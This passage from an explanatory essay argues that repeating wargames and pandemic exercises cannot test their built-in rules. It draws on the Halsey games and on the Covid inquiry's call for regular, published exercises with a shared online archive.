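The number of possible games grows much faster than the number anyone can play. If Red has three options and Blue has two in each exchange of moves, one exchange has six possible results, three exchanges have 216, and five have 7,776. The Halsey team eventually played one game a year.

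Hanley's answer is to pool games from many institutions and add online games, which thousands of people could play. Secrecy is one obstacle, because the sponsors of games at the college control the records. Another is that a computer can log what an online player did but not why. The reason matters little if the player was trying to sink ships, but a great deal if the player moved a fleet as a warning.

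### Why repetition does not test the rules

Playing more games can't show what would follow from a move that the rules exclude. In the Halsey games, Red threatened a third country, Green. In principle, Green could give in, strike first, or wait and defend itself, and Blue could delay its help. In the study, Green always resisted and waited for Red to attack, and Blue always came to its aid, so no number of games could show what would happen if Green surrendered on the first day. US intelligence agencies also supplied the first version of Red's strategies, so any mistake they made about Red's thinking could carry through the whole series.

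A weapon that umpires overrate will do well in all nine games, so agreement between the games does not show that the rules are right.

To test a rule, organisers have to change it and play again. They could halve a weapon's accuracy, let an ally surrender, or start a pandemic script on the first day instead of in the seventh week. This requires little more than another ordinary run, but someone must first suspect that the rule is wrong.

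According to REHIS, a Scottish environmental health body, Hallett's inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would publish the findings within three months and a plan of action within six, and keep all the reports in one online archive, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The deadlines would make findings harder to ignore, although a published plan still needs funding. The archive may do more to improve the exercises' rules, because outsiders could compare several scripts and ask why they all begin so late. Outsiders could not do this before Covid-19. The association that represents English and Welsh councils learned only in autumn 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place.
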